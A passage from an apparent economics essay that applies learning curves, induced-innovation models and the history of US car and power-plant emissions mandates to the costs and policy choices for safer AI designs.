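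American productivity has not recovered. At two recent sites, workers installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost-estimating guidelines assume. Costs were already climbing before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which led to stricter rules and raised them further. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of the country's nuclear project cancellations came before the accident.

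Even when builders learn to cut costs, buyers may not benefit. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) cites an American government study in which construction companies' costs fell with experience, but the effect was statistically significant only when the plant's owner built it. Outside contractors may have kept the savings. A government that bought a safer AI system early would face the same risk, because the developer could learn to make it for less without lowering the price.

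### The traits that predict learning

Companies have tried to make nuclear reactors cheaper by building larger ones, and solar panels and wind turbines cheaper by making more of them. Koomey and colleagues compare the savings from these two approaches and judge that mass production has been far more effective.

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization*, call technologies "granular" if their units are small, cheap and modular, and "lumpy" if they are large, expensive and indivisible. An article about the study in The Next Web (2021) explains that granular technologies improve faster because they offer more opportunities to experiment and learn. France's 58 reactors are fewer than six doublings from the first unit, whereas a company that spends $1 billion on units costing $10,000 each makes 100,000 of them, which is almost 17 doublings.

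A technology's complexity and need for customisation matter as well as its size. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) uses these two traits to explain why 12 low-carbon technologies improved at different rates. Very complex technologies take a long time to refine because engineers can't easily simulate them or test them in a laboratory, according to a summary by IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university. Customisation slows learning because a solution for one site may not work at the next. The Chinese evidence fits this well, since the same industry got faster at the standard part of the job but not at the part that varied.

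Requirements also need to stay stable. When American regulators changed the rules during construction, builders sometimes had to remove finished work and redo it. Strict rules need not cause this rework if builders know them before they start.

These traits are a rough guide. Researchers proposed them after seeing which technologies had become cheap, and different researchers measure complexity and customisation in different ways. The traits also tend to occur together. A typical American reactor was large, complex, customised and subject to changing rules, so we can't work out from its history how much each trait contributed.

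### Carbon capture and cost floors

Carbon capture separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory so that the operator can store it underground. The equipment is large, and engineers have to fit it to each site. Grubler predicted, without cost data for such plants, that coal plants with carbon capture would be especially likely to follow the engineers' rule of thumb that large infrastructure projects cost three times the original estimate. Companies have built too few of these plants for anyone to estimate a reliable learning rate.

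A power station that captures its carbon dioxide would cost more to run than one that releases it, even if companies built thousands of capture plants. Separating and compressing the gas takes energy, which leaves the station with less electricity to sell. If capture takes 20% of the station's output, the operator must burn 25% more fuel for each unit of electricity sold, even if the capture equipment is free. Better equipment can reduce the energy needed, but thermodynamics sets a minimum. For typical coal exhaust, the minimum for separation alone is roughly 4% of the station's output.

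The part of a cost that remains however much experience producers gain is a cost floor. We can add one to the earlier example, in which a safer AI design starts at four times the cost of its rival and has a learning rate of 20%. If F is the floor, as a multiple of the rival's cost, and n is cumulative output as a multiple of today's, the cost of the safer design is

c(n) = F + (4 − F) · n^(−b)

Experience lowers only the part of the cost above the floor. The table shows how much output the design needs to match the cost of a rival, which stays fixed at 1.

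| Floor F | Doublings to parity | Rise in cumulative output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 74-fold |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 420-fold |
| 0.9 | 15.4 | 43,000-fold |
| 1.2 | Never | – |

A cost floor can be easy to miss in early data. With F at 1.2, the first doubling cuts the cost from 4 to 3.44, a fall of 14%. A forecaster who assumed the same percentage fall at every later doubling would predict parity after about nine doublings, but by then the safer design would still cost nearly 60% more than its rival. If the floor is above the rival's cost, a temporary subsidy is not enough, so someone has to keep paying the difference or a government has to restrict or charge for the less safe option.

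A cost floor may come from one design rather than the technology as a whole. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor separates the containment building's steel shell from the surrounding concrete so that air can flow between them and cool the reactor in an emergency. Each layer has to be strong enough to stand by itself, which takes more material. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that automated construction could cut the building's cost by 34% from its 2017 level, and that stronger materials could cut it by 37%. Neither would bring the cost down to its 1976 level, mainly because of the separate shells. Better management can deal with missing tools and idle crews, but removing the added cost of separate shells would require another design change that provides the same protection in a different way.

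### Three kinds of safe AI design

A filter, a small model added as a safeguard, is the safer AI design most like a solar panel, because developers can build and test many versions cheaply and can often use one filter for several models with little customisation. But its requirements are less stable than a solar panel's, because attackers look for ways around it and new models may behave in ways it has not encountered.

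An architecture that developers must train from scratch, as they might for Scientist AI, is more like a reactor, because full-scale training runs are expensive, few and hard to analyse in advance. The French experience suggests that a developer who redesigns the system before each run will save less than one who repeats a design. Researchers can train small versions cheaply, but these may be a poor guide to the dangers of large ones. Similarly, Koomey and colleagues say that the falling costs of small demonstration reactors in the 1950s and early 1960s revealed little about the cost of the 1,000-megawatt reactors that followed.

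A safety proof written separately for each system resembles a reactor even more closely. It would show mathematically that the system meets a formal specification. The work is complex and customised, and any update to the system could invalidate the proof, much as a new rule could force American builders to redo finished work. If a proof costs $10 million and the developer needs a new one for each monthly update, the proofs cost $120 million a year. Reusable methods and automated theorem provers could lower the price of each proof, and they are probably the part of this approach most likely to improve with practice.

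All three comparisons are imperfect because a model can be copied without being trained again, while a second reactor needs its own steel and concrete. If a new architecture costs $1 billion more to train than its rival and then performs 10 billion tasks, the extra training adds only 10 cents to each. Similarly, one proof can cover every identical copy of a system. An expensive, reactor-like design could therefore become affordable because many people use it, even if the developer never learns to make the next one more cheaply.

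Copying also weakens the comparison between filters and solar panels. A factory can improve its process with each panel it makes, but a developer builds a filter once and then copies it, so making a million copies gives the developer no more practice at building filters. The copies also share any flaws, as reactors built to the same design do. Grubler reports that some design flaws forced EDF to make expensive repairs across a whole series of reactors, for example to their lids. A developer can distribute a software repair much more cheaply, but until the repair is made, every system that relies on the filter has the same weakness.

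Software that is cheap to copy still has a minimum running cost. If a filter needs a tenth as much computing power as the agent it checks, it adds 10% to the computing bill. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of running both, so the percentage stays the same. A smaller filter would add less, but might miss more dangerous actions.

Human labour may set a minimum cost for a non-agentic design that replaces an agent. Suppose an agent completes a task for $1, while the non-agentic design costs $3, of which $2 pays for a person to carry out its advice. Even if the AI itself were free, the safer option would still cost twice as much as the agent. The developer could remove the human labour by letting the system act, but that would turn it into an agent.

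The minimum cost of a safety proof is harder to estimate because someone must first define formally what the system must never do. This may be straightforward for a narrow property, such as never writing to a certain file. But nobody yet knows how to write an adequate specification for a property as broad as never causing serious harm, and until someone does, practice at proving theorems will not make the proof affordable.

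## Induced innovation and how prices and subsidies redirect research

Research lowered the cost of solar panels more than manufacturing experience did, and companies did more research because they expected to sell more panels. The cost of a safer AI design may likewise depend more on what developers' researchers choose to work on than on how many systems the developers build.

The British economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one factor of production, such as labour or fuel, becomes expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this the induced innovation hypothesis. They have often applied it to wages, since higher wages should lead companies to develop more labour-saving machines.

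The induced innovation hypothesis is not encouraging for safer AI. An agent saves more labour than a system that only gives advice, so high wages favour research on agents. Accidents are also a cost, but when an AI system harms a stranger, the developer pays only if a court or a tax makes it pay. Without liability or a tax, developers have much less reason to invent systems that cause fewer accidents.

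### Energy prices and household appliances

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), tested Hicks's idea on three household appliances. They collected details of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, mainly from Sears catalogues published between 1958 and 1993. For each appliance, they estimated how much more an efficient model cost to make than a similar one that used more energy. They then tested whether this extra cost shrank after energy prices rose, allowing manufacturers three years to redesign their products.

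In 1975, a room air conditioner that used 10% less energy cost about 4% more to make. A 10% rise in electricity prices was associated with a drop of about a tenth in that extra cost, to roughly 3.6%. The association for central air conditioners was in the same direction but statistically weaker.

Prices had no detectable effect on the premium for gas water heaters, even though gas prices rose by about 85% between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, compared with 35% for electricity. Using 10% less energy added about 40% to the cost of a water heater, so engineers may have had few affordable ideas to pursue. If so, AI could face the same problem, because a high price on accidents won't produce a safer design if nobody knows how to build one.

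Like an alignment tax, the efficiency premium is the extra cost of a product that does less harm. Higher energy prices seem to have reduced it by changing what engineers worked on. Newell and colleagues found no clear effect on the overall pace of innovation.

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), a working paper, estimated that rising energy prices were associated with a quarter to a half of the improvement in average energy efficiency over two decades. Much of the rest seems to have come from technical progress that would have happened anyway. Efficiency also responded more strongly to prices after the government required energy labels, presumably because buyers could then see which products would save them money. Buyers of AI have no equivalent label for safety.

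The study uses catalogue prices to estimate production costs, which works only if the retailer's markup stayed fairly constant. It found that innovation in room air conditioners shifted towards efficiency while federal standards were coming into force, but something else that changed in those years could have caused the shift.

### Energy prices and patents

Patents allow a broader test because they cover many technologies at once. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) compared American energy prices with patents for energy technologies from 1970 to 1994. He also used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to later inventors. Higher prices and better existing knowledge both led to significantly more patents, and leaving knowledge out of the analysis underestimated the effect of prices.

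*Fueling the innovative process* extended this approach to cars, comparing patents for fuel-efficient technology with oil prices from 1980 to 1998. But fuel-efficient engines still burn fuel, so these patents don't show whether high prices also encourage research on replacements for those engines.

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) divided car patents from 80 countries into clean ones, such as those for electric and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones for internal combustion engines. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to continue whichever kind of research they had done before.

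Patent counts don't measure how much any invention reduced costs. Still, together with the appliance study, they are good evidence that prices can redirect research, at least where inventors already have something to build on.

### How researchers choose between clean and dirty technology

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy in which both prices and existing technology influence research. The economy has a clean sector and a dirty sector, whose outputs can partly replace each other, as wind power can replace coal power. In each period, every scientist chooses one sector. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage and profits from it for one period. Later scientists in the same sector build on the improvement, but those in the other sector learn nothing from it.

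Scientists choose the sector where they expect more profit. With c for clean and d for dirty, the ratio of expected profits is

Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) · (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) · (L_c / L_d) · (A_c / A_d)

Here η is the chance that a scientist succeeds, p is the price of the sector's output, L is the number of workers in the sector, and A is the average productivity of its machines at the start of the period. The constant α measures how important machines are in production and is one third in the paper's numerical example.

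The price effect directs research towards the less advanced sector, because its output is scarcer and more expensive. The market-size effect directs research towards the sector with more workers, because they need more machines. Existing productivity favours research in the more advanced sector, because a 10% improvement is worth more on a good machine than on a poor one.

The balance between these effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε. If the price of clean output rises by 1% relative to dirty output, buyers reduce the ratio of clean to dirty purchases by about ε per cent. When ε is greater than 1, the two are substitutes, and the more advanced sector attracts more research. If we work out prices and employment from productivity, and ignore progress made within the current period, the ratio becomes

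Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) · (A_c / A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

Suppose clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector, and ε is 3. The exponent is then 4/3, so clean research earns only about 40% as much as dirty research. Every scientist chooses dirty research, which widens the productivity gap and makes clean research less profitable in the next period. Without intervention, dirty output in the model keeps growing until it causes an environmental disaster.

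### When a temporary subsidy is enough

In this example, a subsidy that multiplies the profit from clean research by a little more than 2.5 would persuade scientists to switch. If clean machines then improve by 2% a year, as in the paper's numerical example, they catch up with dirty machines in about 35 years. Clean research is more profitable from then on, so the government can end the subsidy.

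However, redirecting research does not always stop the pollution. Better clean machines make the economy richer, which also increases demand for dirty goods. Production of dirty goods falls only if clean and dirty goods are such close substitutes that buyers' switch to clean goods outweighs this extra demand. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this requires ε to be greater than 1/(1−α), or 1.5 when α is one third.

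The table applies their equations to clean machines that start half as productive as dirty ones. The third column shows the long-run trend once all scientists do clean research.

| Elasticity ε | Profit from clean research, relative to dirty | Yearly change in dirty output | Can a temporary subsidy prevent disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 91% | +0.4% | No |
| 3 | 40% | −2% | Yes, if it starts early enough |
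| 10 | 1.6% | −11% | Yes, if it starts early enough |

When clean and dirty technologies are poor substitutes, a small subsidy can redirect research, but dirty output keeps growing, so the government needs permanent restrictions or taxes. If they are very close substitutes, the same productivity gap requires a much larger subsidy, because few buyers want an inferior version of nearly the same thing. But buyers leave the dirty technology quickly once the clean one is ahead.

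If ε is below 1, the goods are complements, so using more of one increases the need for the other. Scientists then end up dividing their work so that both technologies advance together, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect.

"Temporary" can still mean decades. In the paper's simulations of the best policy, clean inputs took about 30 years to exceed 90% of production when ε was 10. When ε was 3, they took more than a century, even when the government switched all research to clean technology immediately.

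The best policy in the model combines a research subsidy with a tax on dirty output. The tax reduces pollution now, while the subsidy improves clean technology for later. A government could redirect research with the tax alone, but in one simulation the tax would have to start 40 times as high as it would with the subsidy.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider clean research that only reduces pollution from existing machines, such as research on chimney filters. In that case, the subsidy works but must be permanent, because the dirty technology remains in use and the government has to keep paying scientists to clean it up as it grows. This also slows economic growth, because those scientists would otherwise make machines more productive.

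### Displaced research and the cost of delay

A research subsidy may draw people away from other useful work. In the model, a fixed number of scientists all do either clean or dirty research, so a subsidy for clean research can only draw them from dirty research, which is part of its aim. A real subsidy could also draw them from medicine or agriculture, and the model cannot account for that loss.

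The effect of funding a non-agentic AI design depends on whom the money attracts. If it attracts people who would otherwise make agents more capable, it speeds up work on the safer design and slows the development of agents. If it attracts people who would otherwise test agents for dangerous behaviour, it could make AI less safe until the new design is ready. Funding could also bring in newcomers, but training them takes time.

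The subsidy also has to move many scientists. If they are equally productive in both sectors, clean technology catches up only while more than half of them work on it. At the rates in our example, if a subsidy raises the share working on clean technology from 1% to 10%, the gap still widens by about 1.6% a year, compared with just under 2% before.

This result is probably too pessimistic for AI. The model assumes that clean research gains nothing from dirty research, which is a reasonable simplification for wind turbines and coal plants. But a non-agentic AI system can use many of the same chips, data and training methods as an agent, so its developers benefit from some of their rivals' work. With enough of this spillover, a fairly small group might keep up if it can solve the problems specific to its own design.

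Delay makes switching more expensive, because dirty technology improves while clean technology stands still. In our example, if the government waits ten years, catching up takes 45 years instead of 35, so clean technology reaches parity twenty years later than if the subsidy had started at once. Parity is also postponed by twice the delay when technologies advance faster. If two AI designs improve at the same speed when researchers work on them, a six-month delay in moving all the researchers to the safer one postpones parity by a year.

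Acemoglu and colleagues simulated a ten-year delay in government intervention. When clean and dirty technologies were close substitutes and the government valued future people almost as much as present ones, the delay reduced welfare as much as an 8.5% cut in consumption in every period. The loss is larger when the substitutes are closer, because most of the extra progress in dirty technology becomes worthless after the switch to clean technology.

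### Are safer and less safe AI designs close substitutes?

We can apply the model to AI by replacing "clean" and "dirty" with "safer" and "less safe". Agents are ahead of non-agentic designs in capability and sales, so a company expects more profit from improving an agent. Even if its researchers think a non-agentic design would be better in the long run, the company still has a reason to assign them to agents.

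Whether temporary subsidies could change this depends on how readily buyers would switch. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that clean and fossil energy are close substitutes, at least once clean energy is easy to store and transport, because both provide the same service. They did not estimate the elasticity of substitution, and nobody seems to have measured it for safer and less safe AI. It probably varies widely between tasks.

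A non-agentic system could completely replace an agent for a bank that only wants to know how likely a borrower is to default. If both systems are equally accurate, the bank will buy the cheaper one. The same is largely true of medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and checking a proof for errors. For these tasks, a temporary research subsidy could be enough.

By contrast, a company that wants software to repair its servers overnight would still have to pay an engineer to get up and fix the fault if it used a non-agentic system. It would probably keep the agent, however good the advice became. For tasks like this, subsidised research might produce an excellent adviser without much reducing the use of agents.

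The elasticity could rise over time. For example, a developer might connect a non-agentic system to simple software that carries out a short list of approved actions while the engineer sleeps. Lengthening the list would make the combination a better substitute for an agent, but also more like an agent itself.

Safeguards added to an agent are more like the chimney filter. They reduce the harm from a less safe technology without replacing it, so in the model they would need support for as long as people used agents. An add-on safeguard is usually cheaper at first, but a replacement might eventually compete without support. Safeguards that customers want for their own protection, such as one that stops an agent from deleting their files, are an exception because developers can profit from improving them without a subsidy.

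As companies use up the cheapest oil, the rest becomes more expensive to extract, which also makes clean research more attractive. In the model, this can be enough to prevent a disaster without government action. Scarcity is unlikely to drive AI developers towards the safer design in the same way, because agents do not depend on a scarce fuel that non-agentic systems can do without.

### What to do when harm is discovered late

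Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone knows from the start which technology is harmful. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) drops this assumption in a model inspired by the debate over AI. Researchers can work on two designs, A and B, and either may prove harmful. In the main version of the model, people can find out whether a design is harmful only by using it.

Even if neither design causes harm, too many researchers work on the one that is ahead. Researchers working on the same design share the profits from success, so each considers the average reward and ignores how little one more person adds. This gives governments some reason to support the weaker design before they know whether the leading one is dangerous.

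Suppose A is ahead, B has made no progress, and users then discover that A is harmful. Gans concludes that it is sometimes better to "double down" by putting more researchers on A, even though the natural response is to move most of them to B.

Suppose each advance in a design is worth $10 to a typical user, and a dangerous design does $12 of harm. After one advance, design A does $2 more harm than good, so people should stop using it. After a second advance it would be worth $20, or $8 after subtracting the harm. A first advance in design B would be worth $10, but B may carry the same $12 harm. If the chance of that is 10%, B's expected value is $8.80, and it should get most of the researchers. If the chance is 30%, B's expected value falls to $6.40, and A should get most of them.

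In general, A should get more than half of the researchers when the chance that B is harmful exceeds (δ − Δ)/δ, where Δ is the value of one advance and δ is the size of the harm. In the example, that threshold is one in six.

Doubling down leaves A as harmful as before but makes it useful enough to justify the harm, which is possible only if the harm is moderate. If the harm in our example cost $25 instead of $12, even the improved version of A would not be worth using, and Gans accepts that the case for a ban would then be stronger. The argument assumes that the harm stays the same as the technology improves. In an extension where harm grows in proportion to quality, no further research can make a harmful technology worth using.

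This makes the argument much more convincing for some AI risks than for others. It could apply to a medical system that makes occasional mistakes but saves more lives as it improves. It is much weaker for a loss of human control over AI, where the harm could be enormous and a more capable system would probably be more dangerous.

Gans also compares four policies for a design that has proved harmful. A ban on research is the worst, because people can go on using the existing version. A ban on using the design does better, and a tax on its use does at least as well as that ban. Legal liability for actual harm does at least as well as the tax, because it also makes companies consider the risk from B, whereas the tax applies only to designs already known to be harmful. Gans therefore advises policymakers to be cautious about imposing heavy restrictions in advance.

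But liability works only if the company can pay. The model caps the penalty at the value the technology has created, and when this cap applies, companies adopt risky designs too readily. In a catastrophe, the damage could far exceed the developer's assets, and there might be no functioning court to enforce the penalty. The ranking is therefore more reliable for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes.

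The two models lead to different advice about late discovery mainly because their assumptions about the alternative differ. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the clean technology really is clean, so waiting only makes the switch more expensive. In Gans's model, B might turn out to be as harmful as A. Non-agentic AI falls between these cases because people could still build an agent from it. The case for redirecting research early is stronger the more confident researchers are that non-agentic AI is safer and the more harm they expect from agents.

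Testing can reduce this uncertainty before anyone uses either design. In another extension of Gans's model, laboratory research can reveal harm, which gives a government reason to fund that research first and to be more careful about adoption. For AI, this would mean funding tests of both non-agentic systems and agents while they are still small, since deciding which deserves the larger subsidy requires evidence about both.

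## Emissions-control mandates and the cost of compliance

Subsidies and taxes redirect research by changing what is profitable. A technology-forcing mandate is blunter, because companies that miss the deadline can no longer sell their product. The United States tried this on cars and coal-fired power stations from 1970. Both industries eventually met limits they had said would be ruinous, but carmakers met two of the three main limits five or six years late and the third eighteen years late.

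### The car standards of 1970

Carmakers had little reason to clean up exhaust voluntarily, because the buyer would pay for the equipment while everyone who breathed the air would benefit. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay emission controls, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling on the standards that followed.

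Congress amended the Clean Air Act on the last day of 1970. The law required 1975-model cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. Models from 1976 also had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) note in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* that Congress chose the limits to protect health, without regard to cost. The fine was up to $10,000 for each car that exceeded them, more than most new cars cost. However, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standards for a year if companies had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was still not available.

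Car and oil companies predicted that emissions mandates would be disastrous. The Ford executive Lee Iacocca warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy" (quoted in Lee, Hounshell and Veloso 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). In 1973, Chrysler told newspaper readers that owning and driving a car could cost $1,300 more after 1975, and the oil company Mobil ran an advertisement headed "The $66 billion mistake".

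### The fight over the first deadline

Five manufacturers applied for a suspension of the emission limits in the spring of 1972. The EPA gathered results from 500 test vehicles, 116 of them run by makers of catalysts and other emission controls. Only one vehicle had met the limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply.

William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused the suspension anyway. He started from each car's emissions at 4,000 miles and adjusted them for wear, lead in the fuel, and the difference between prototypes and production cars. He also assumed owners would replace the catalyst once. On this basis he predicted that manufacturers could probably comply.

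Ruckelshaus had to rely on prediction partly because the industry knew so little collectively. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* notes that a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls since 1969. The suppliers' test results were presumably a useful check on the carmakers' claims, since suppliers stood to gain from strict standards and carmakers from lenient ones.

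George Allen, an EPA official, argued that wrongly refusing to suspend the standards was also safer than wrongly suspending them. If the technology wasn't ready, the EPA could relax the standards later, but if it suspended them unnecessarily, it probably could not restore them in time. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. About one American job in seven depended on the car industry, and the court thought everyone could foresee that the government would relax the standards late rather than shut the industry down.

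Relaxing the standard late would also hurt the company that had tried hardest to meet it. Ford was ahead of General Motors on catalysts, but cars with strong emission controls accelerated more slowly and used more fuel. If General Motors missed the deadline, the government would probably relax the standard for everyone, and Ford would then have factories equipped to build cars that customers liked less.

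We can put the court's point as a condition for when a company should prepare. Let p be the chance that the government enforces the deadline, L the loss from having nothing legal to sell, K the cost of preparing, and D the disadvantage of having prepared if the government relaxes the standard. Preparing is worthwhile if

p · L > K + (1 − p) · D

If L is $1 billion, K is $100 million and D is $200 million, the company should prepare only if it thinks enforcement is more than 25% likely. Without the disadvantage D, the threshold would be 10%. Each company also affects p, the likelihood of enforcement, because the government is more likely to retreat when several companies are unready. Chen and colleagues report that Chrysler spent only 10–16% as much on emissions research as General Motors and Ford, which led to suspicions that it was stalling, though it was also the smallest of the three.

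In February 1973 the court sent the case back to the EPA without ordering a suspension itself, as ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) notes. Ruckelshaus then postponed the 90% cut and set interim limits. Time magazine reported that he had outraged both sides about equally. Campaigner Ralph Nader called the decision a capitulation, while the chairman of General Motors was "dismayed" that the interim limits were still so strict.

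### How carmakers met the limits

Most manufacturers met the interim limits in 1975 with an oxidation catalyst, a device in the exhaust pipe coated with metals such as platinum. It helps carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA also had to regulate the oil industry. From 1974 it introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol for cars with catalytic converters, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*.

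An oxidation catalyst cannot remove nitrogen oxides, because that requires taking oxygen away rather than adding it. The three-way catalyst, which spread in 1980 and 1981, does both at once, but only if the engine burns fuel and air in almost exactly the right ratio. An oxygen sensor therefore monitors the exhaust, and a computer continually adjusts the fuel. Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) describes how this electronic engine control later kept developing independently of the emissions mandates.

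A *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975) reported that the EPA was preparing to decide on another one-year suspension of the standards, this time for 1977 models. Congress postponed the standards again in 1977 and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides. The table gives the federal limits in grams per mile.

| Model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
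| Before any controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Planned in 1970 | 0.41 by 1975 | 3.4 by 1975 | 0.4 by 1976 |

Even the 1981 limits had exceptions. The EPA let about a third of petrol cars in 1981 and 1982 emit up to 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and small American manufacturers could get a waiver from the nitrogen oxide limit. Carmakers did not have to meet the original nitrogen oxide limit until 1994.

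The delays did less harm than they might have because the interim limits were still strict. They halved the permitted emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in a single year, and carmakers had to put catalysts on most new cars to meet them.

Emission controls on a 1981 car cost roughly $875–1,350 in 2002 prices, according to estimates that Chen and colleagues collected. The cost per car rose as the limits tightened, then fell slightly between 1981 and 1994, while the limits stayed the same. Chrysler's $1,300 figure would be about $5,300 in 2002 prices, but it included five years of extra fuel and maintenance, so we can't tell how far Chrysler exaggerated by comparing it directly with these estimates.

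### Patents for emission controls

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, concluded that the standards led both carmakers and their suppliers to innovate. In a more detailed earlier version, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (2007), they found 2,098 successful American patent applications for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. They searched by keyword as well as patent category, and read the abstracts to remove irrelevant applications.

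Patent applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, declined from the middle of the decade and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. They rose again around 1990, the year of the next major tightening of the rules. The study measured the strictness of the rules by the estimated cost of emission controls per car. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, and the effect was stronger in the earlier period, when the law required more.

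In 1978–81 the relationship was weakly negative, although the limits were still tightening. Lee and colleagues suggest that this was because Congress had just postponed the 90% cut. If so, the postponement let companies install existing equipment later and also reduced the search for better equipment.

In *Innovation and Technology Policy*, Lee and colleagues estimated a single effect for the whole period, and it was not statistically significant. They plausibly attribute this to the 1980s, when no new rules were introduced, but that means the result depends on how researchers divide up the years. Patents also don't show whether companies paid for this research by cutting other research. Still, the timing of the two surges and the industry's resistance to catalysts make it hard to believe that the market would have produced catalysts as quickly without the law.

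### Scrubbers at power stations

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, from the exhaust of a coal-fired power station. The usual type sprays the gas with a mixture of limestone and water, which reacts with the sulphur dioxide to form a solid. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national emissions limits for new power stations in 1971, and stricter rules at the end of the 1970s effectively required most new coal plants to install scrubbers.

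*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) examines how government action affected SO2 control technology. Inventors filed few patents before the late 1960s, even though the government was already funding research, and filed many more once national limits looked likely. *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants*, which drew on patents, interviews, conference papers and cost data, likewise concludes that regulation stimulated invention even before it took effect. Creating demand for the technology seems to have stimulated invention more effectively than research funding did.

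Patent counts may understate the effect of research funding, since publicly funded scientists often publish their results without patenting them. Even so, if safer AI has no future customers, subsidizing research on it may produce fewer usable inventions than the models of clean and dirty research imply.

Scrubbers became more expensive before they became cheaper. Early units clogged and corroded, so utilities added spare equipment to keep power stations running when a scrubber failed. Engineers then used this experience to make the design simpler and more reliable. The same research group later estimated that the capital cost fell by about 11% with each doubling of installed capacity. At that rate, a design that costs four times as much as an alternative needs about 12 doublings to match its cost. Data from the first few years alone would have shown a negative learning rate, as with nuclear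 power.

Controls for nitrogen oxides at power stations developed in a similar way. In *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies*, Yeh, Rubin and colleagues found that significant innovation came only after governments adopted strict limits, and that costs then fell as utilities installed more equipment.

The form of the rule also affected what engineers tried to improve. Before 1990, a new power station that had to remove 90% of its sulphur dioxide gained nothing by removing 95%. In 1990 Congress created a national market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which opened in 1995 and let power stations sell any permits they did not need.

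If a power station's coal would release 50,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without a scrubber, raising the scrubber's removal rate from 90% to 95% cuts emissions by another 2,500 tons. The extra cut was worth nothing to the owner under the old rule, but it would be worth $375,000 a year if permits sold for $150 a ton.

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, found that scrubber inventions before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did little to increase the share of sulphur they removed, while later inventions did increase that share. The number of scrubber patents had peaked before permit trading began, so the permit market redirected invention without increasing it.

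A pass-or-fail safety standard for AI would probably have the same effect as the early scrubber rules. Developers would look for cheaper ways to pass, which would reduce the alignment tax, but they would have no reason to make a system much safer than the standard required.

### California's zero-emission vehicle rule

Catalysts and scrubbers were added to engines and coal furnaces without replacing them. In 1990 California tried to force carmakers to replace the engine. Its air regulator required 2% of the cars that large manufacturers sold in the state in 1998 to emit nothing from the tailpipe, rising to 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars.

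In 1996 the regulator dropped the requirements for 1998–2002, and later amendments let manufacturers meet much of the remaining target with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. The reason, according to ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), was that manufacturers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable cost. Lee and colleagues still credit the rule with encouraging the development of hybrids and other very clean cars.

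California strengthened the rule in 2012 and again in 2022, when it set a target for all new cars sold by 2035 to be zero-emission, with some plug-in hybrids allowed. By then, battery packs cost about a tenth of what they had in 2010. The rule gave manufacturers some early reason to work on electric cars, but much of the early progress in lithium-ion batteries came from their use in phones and laptops, and China later became the largest market for electric cars. The rule remained politically vulnerable even after the technology had improved. In June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution revoking the federal permission that California needed for its 2035 target, and the state sued.

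The 1990 electric-car rule can be usefully compared with the 1970 law that led to the catalytic converter, because both applied to the same companies. By 1972, engineers already had catalysts that nearly worked, and fitting them required fairly modest changes to the car. An electric car in 1990 needed a battery that nobody could make at an acceptable price, and it had to compete with petrol cars that had been developed for decades. Manufacturers took about ten years after the 1970 law to reach the three-way catalyst, but more than twenty years after the 1990 rule to sell electric cars in large numbers.

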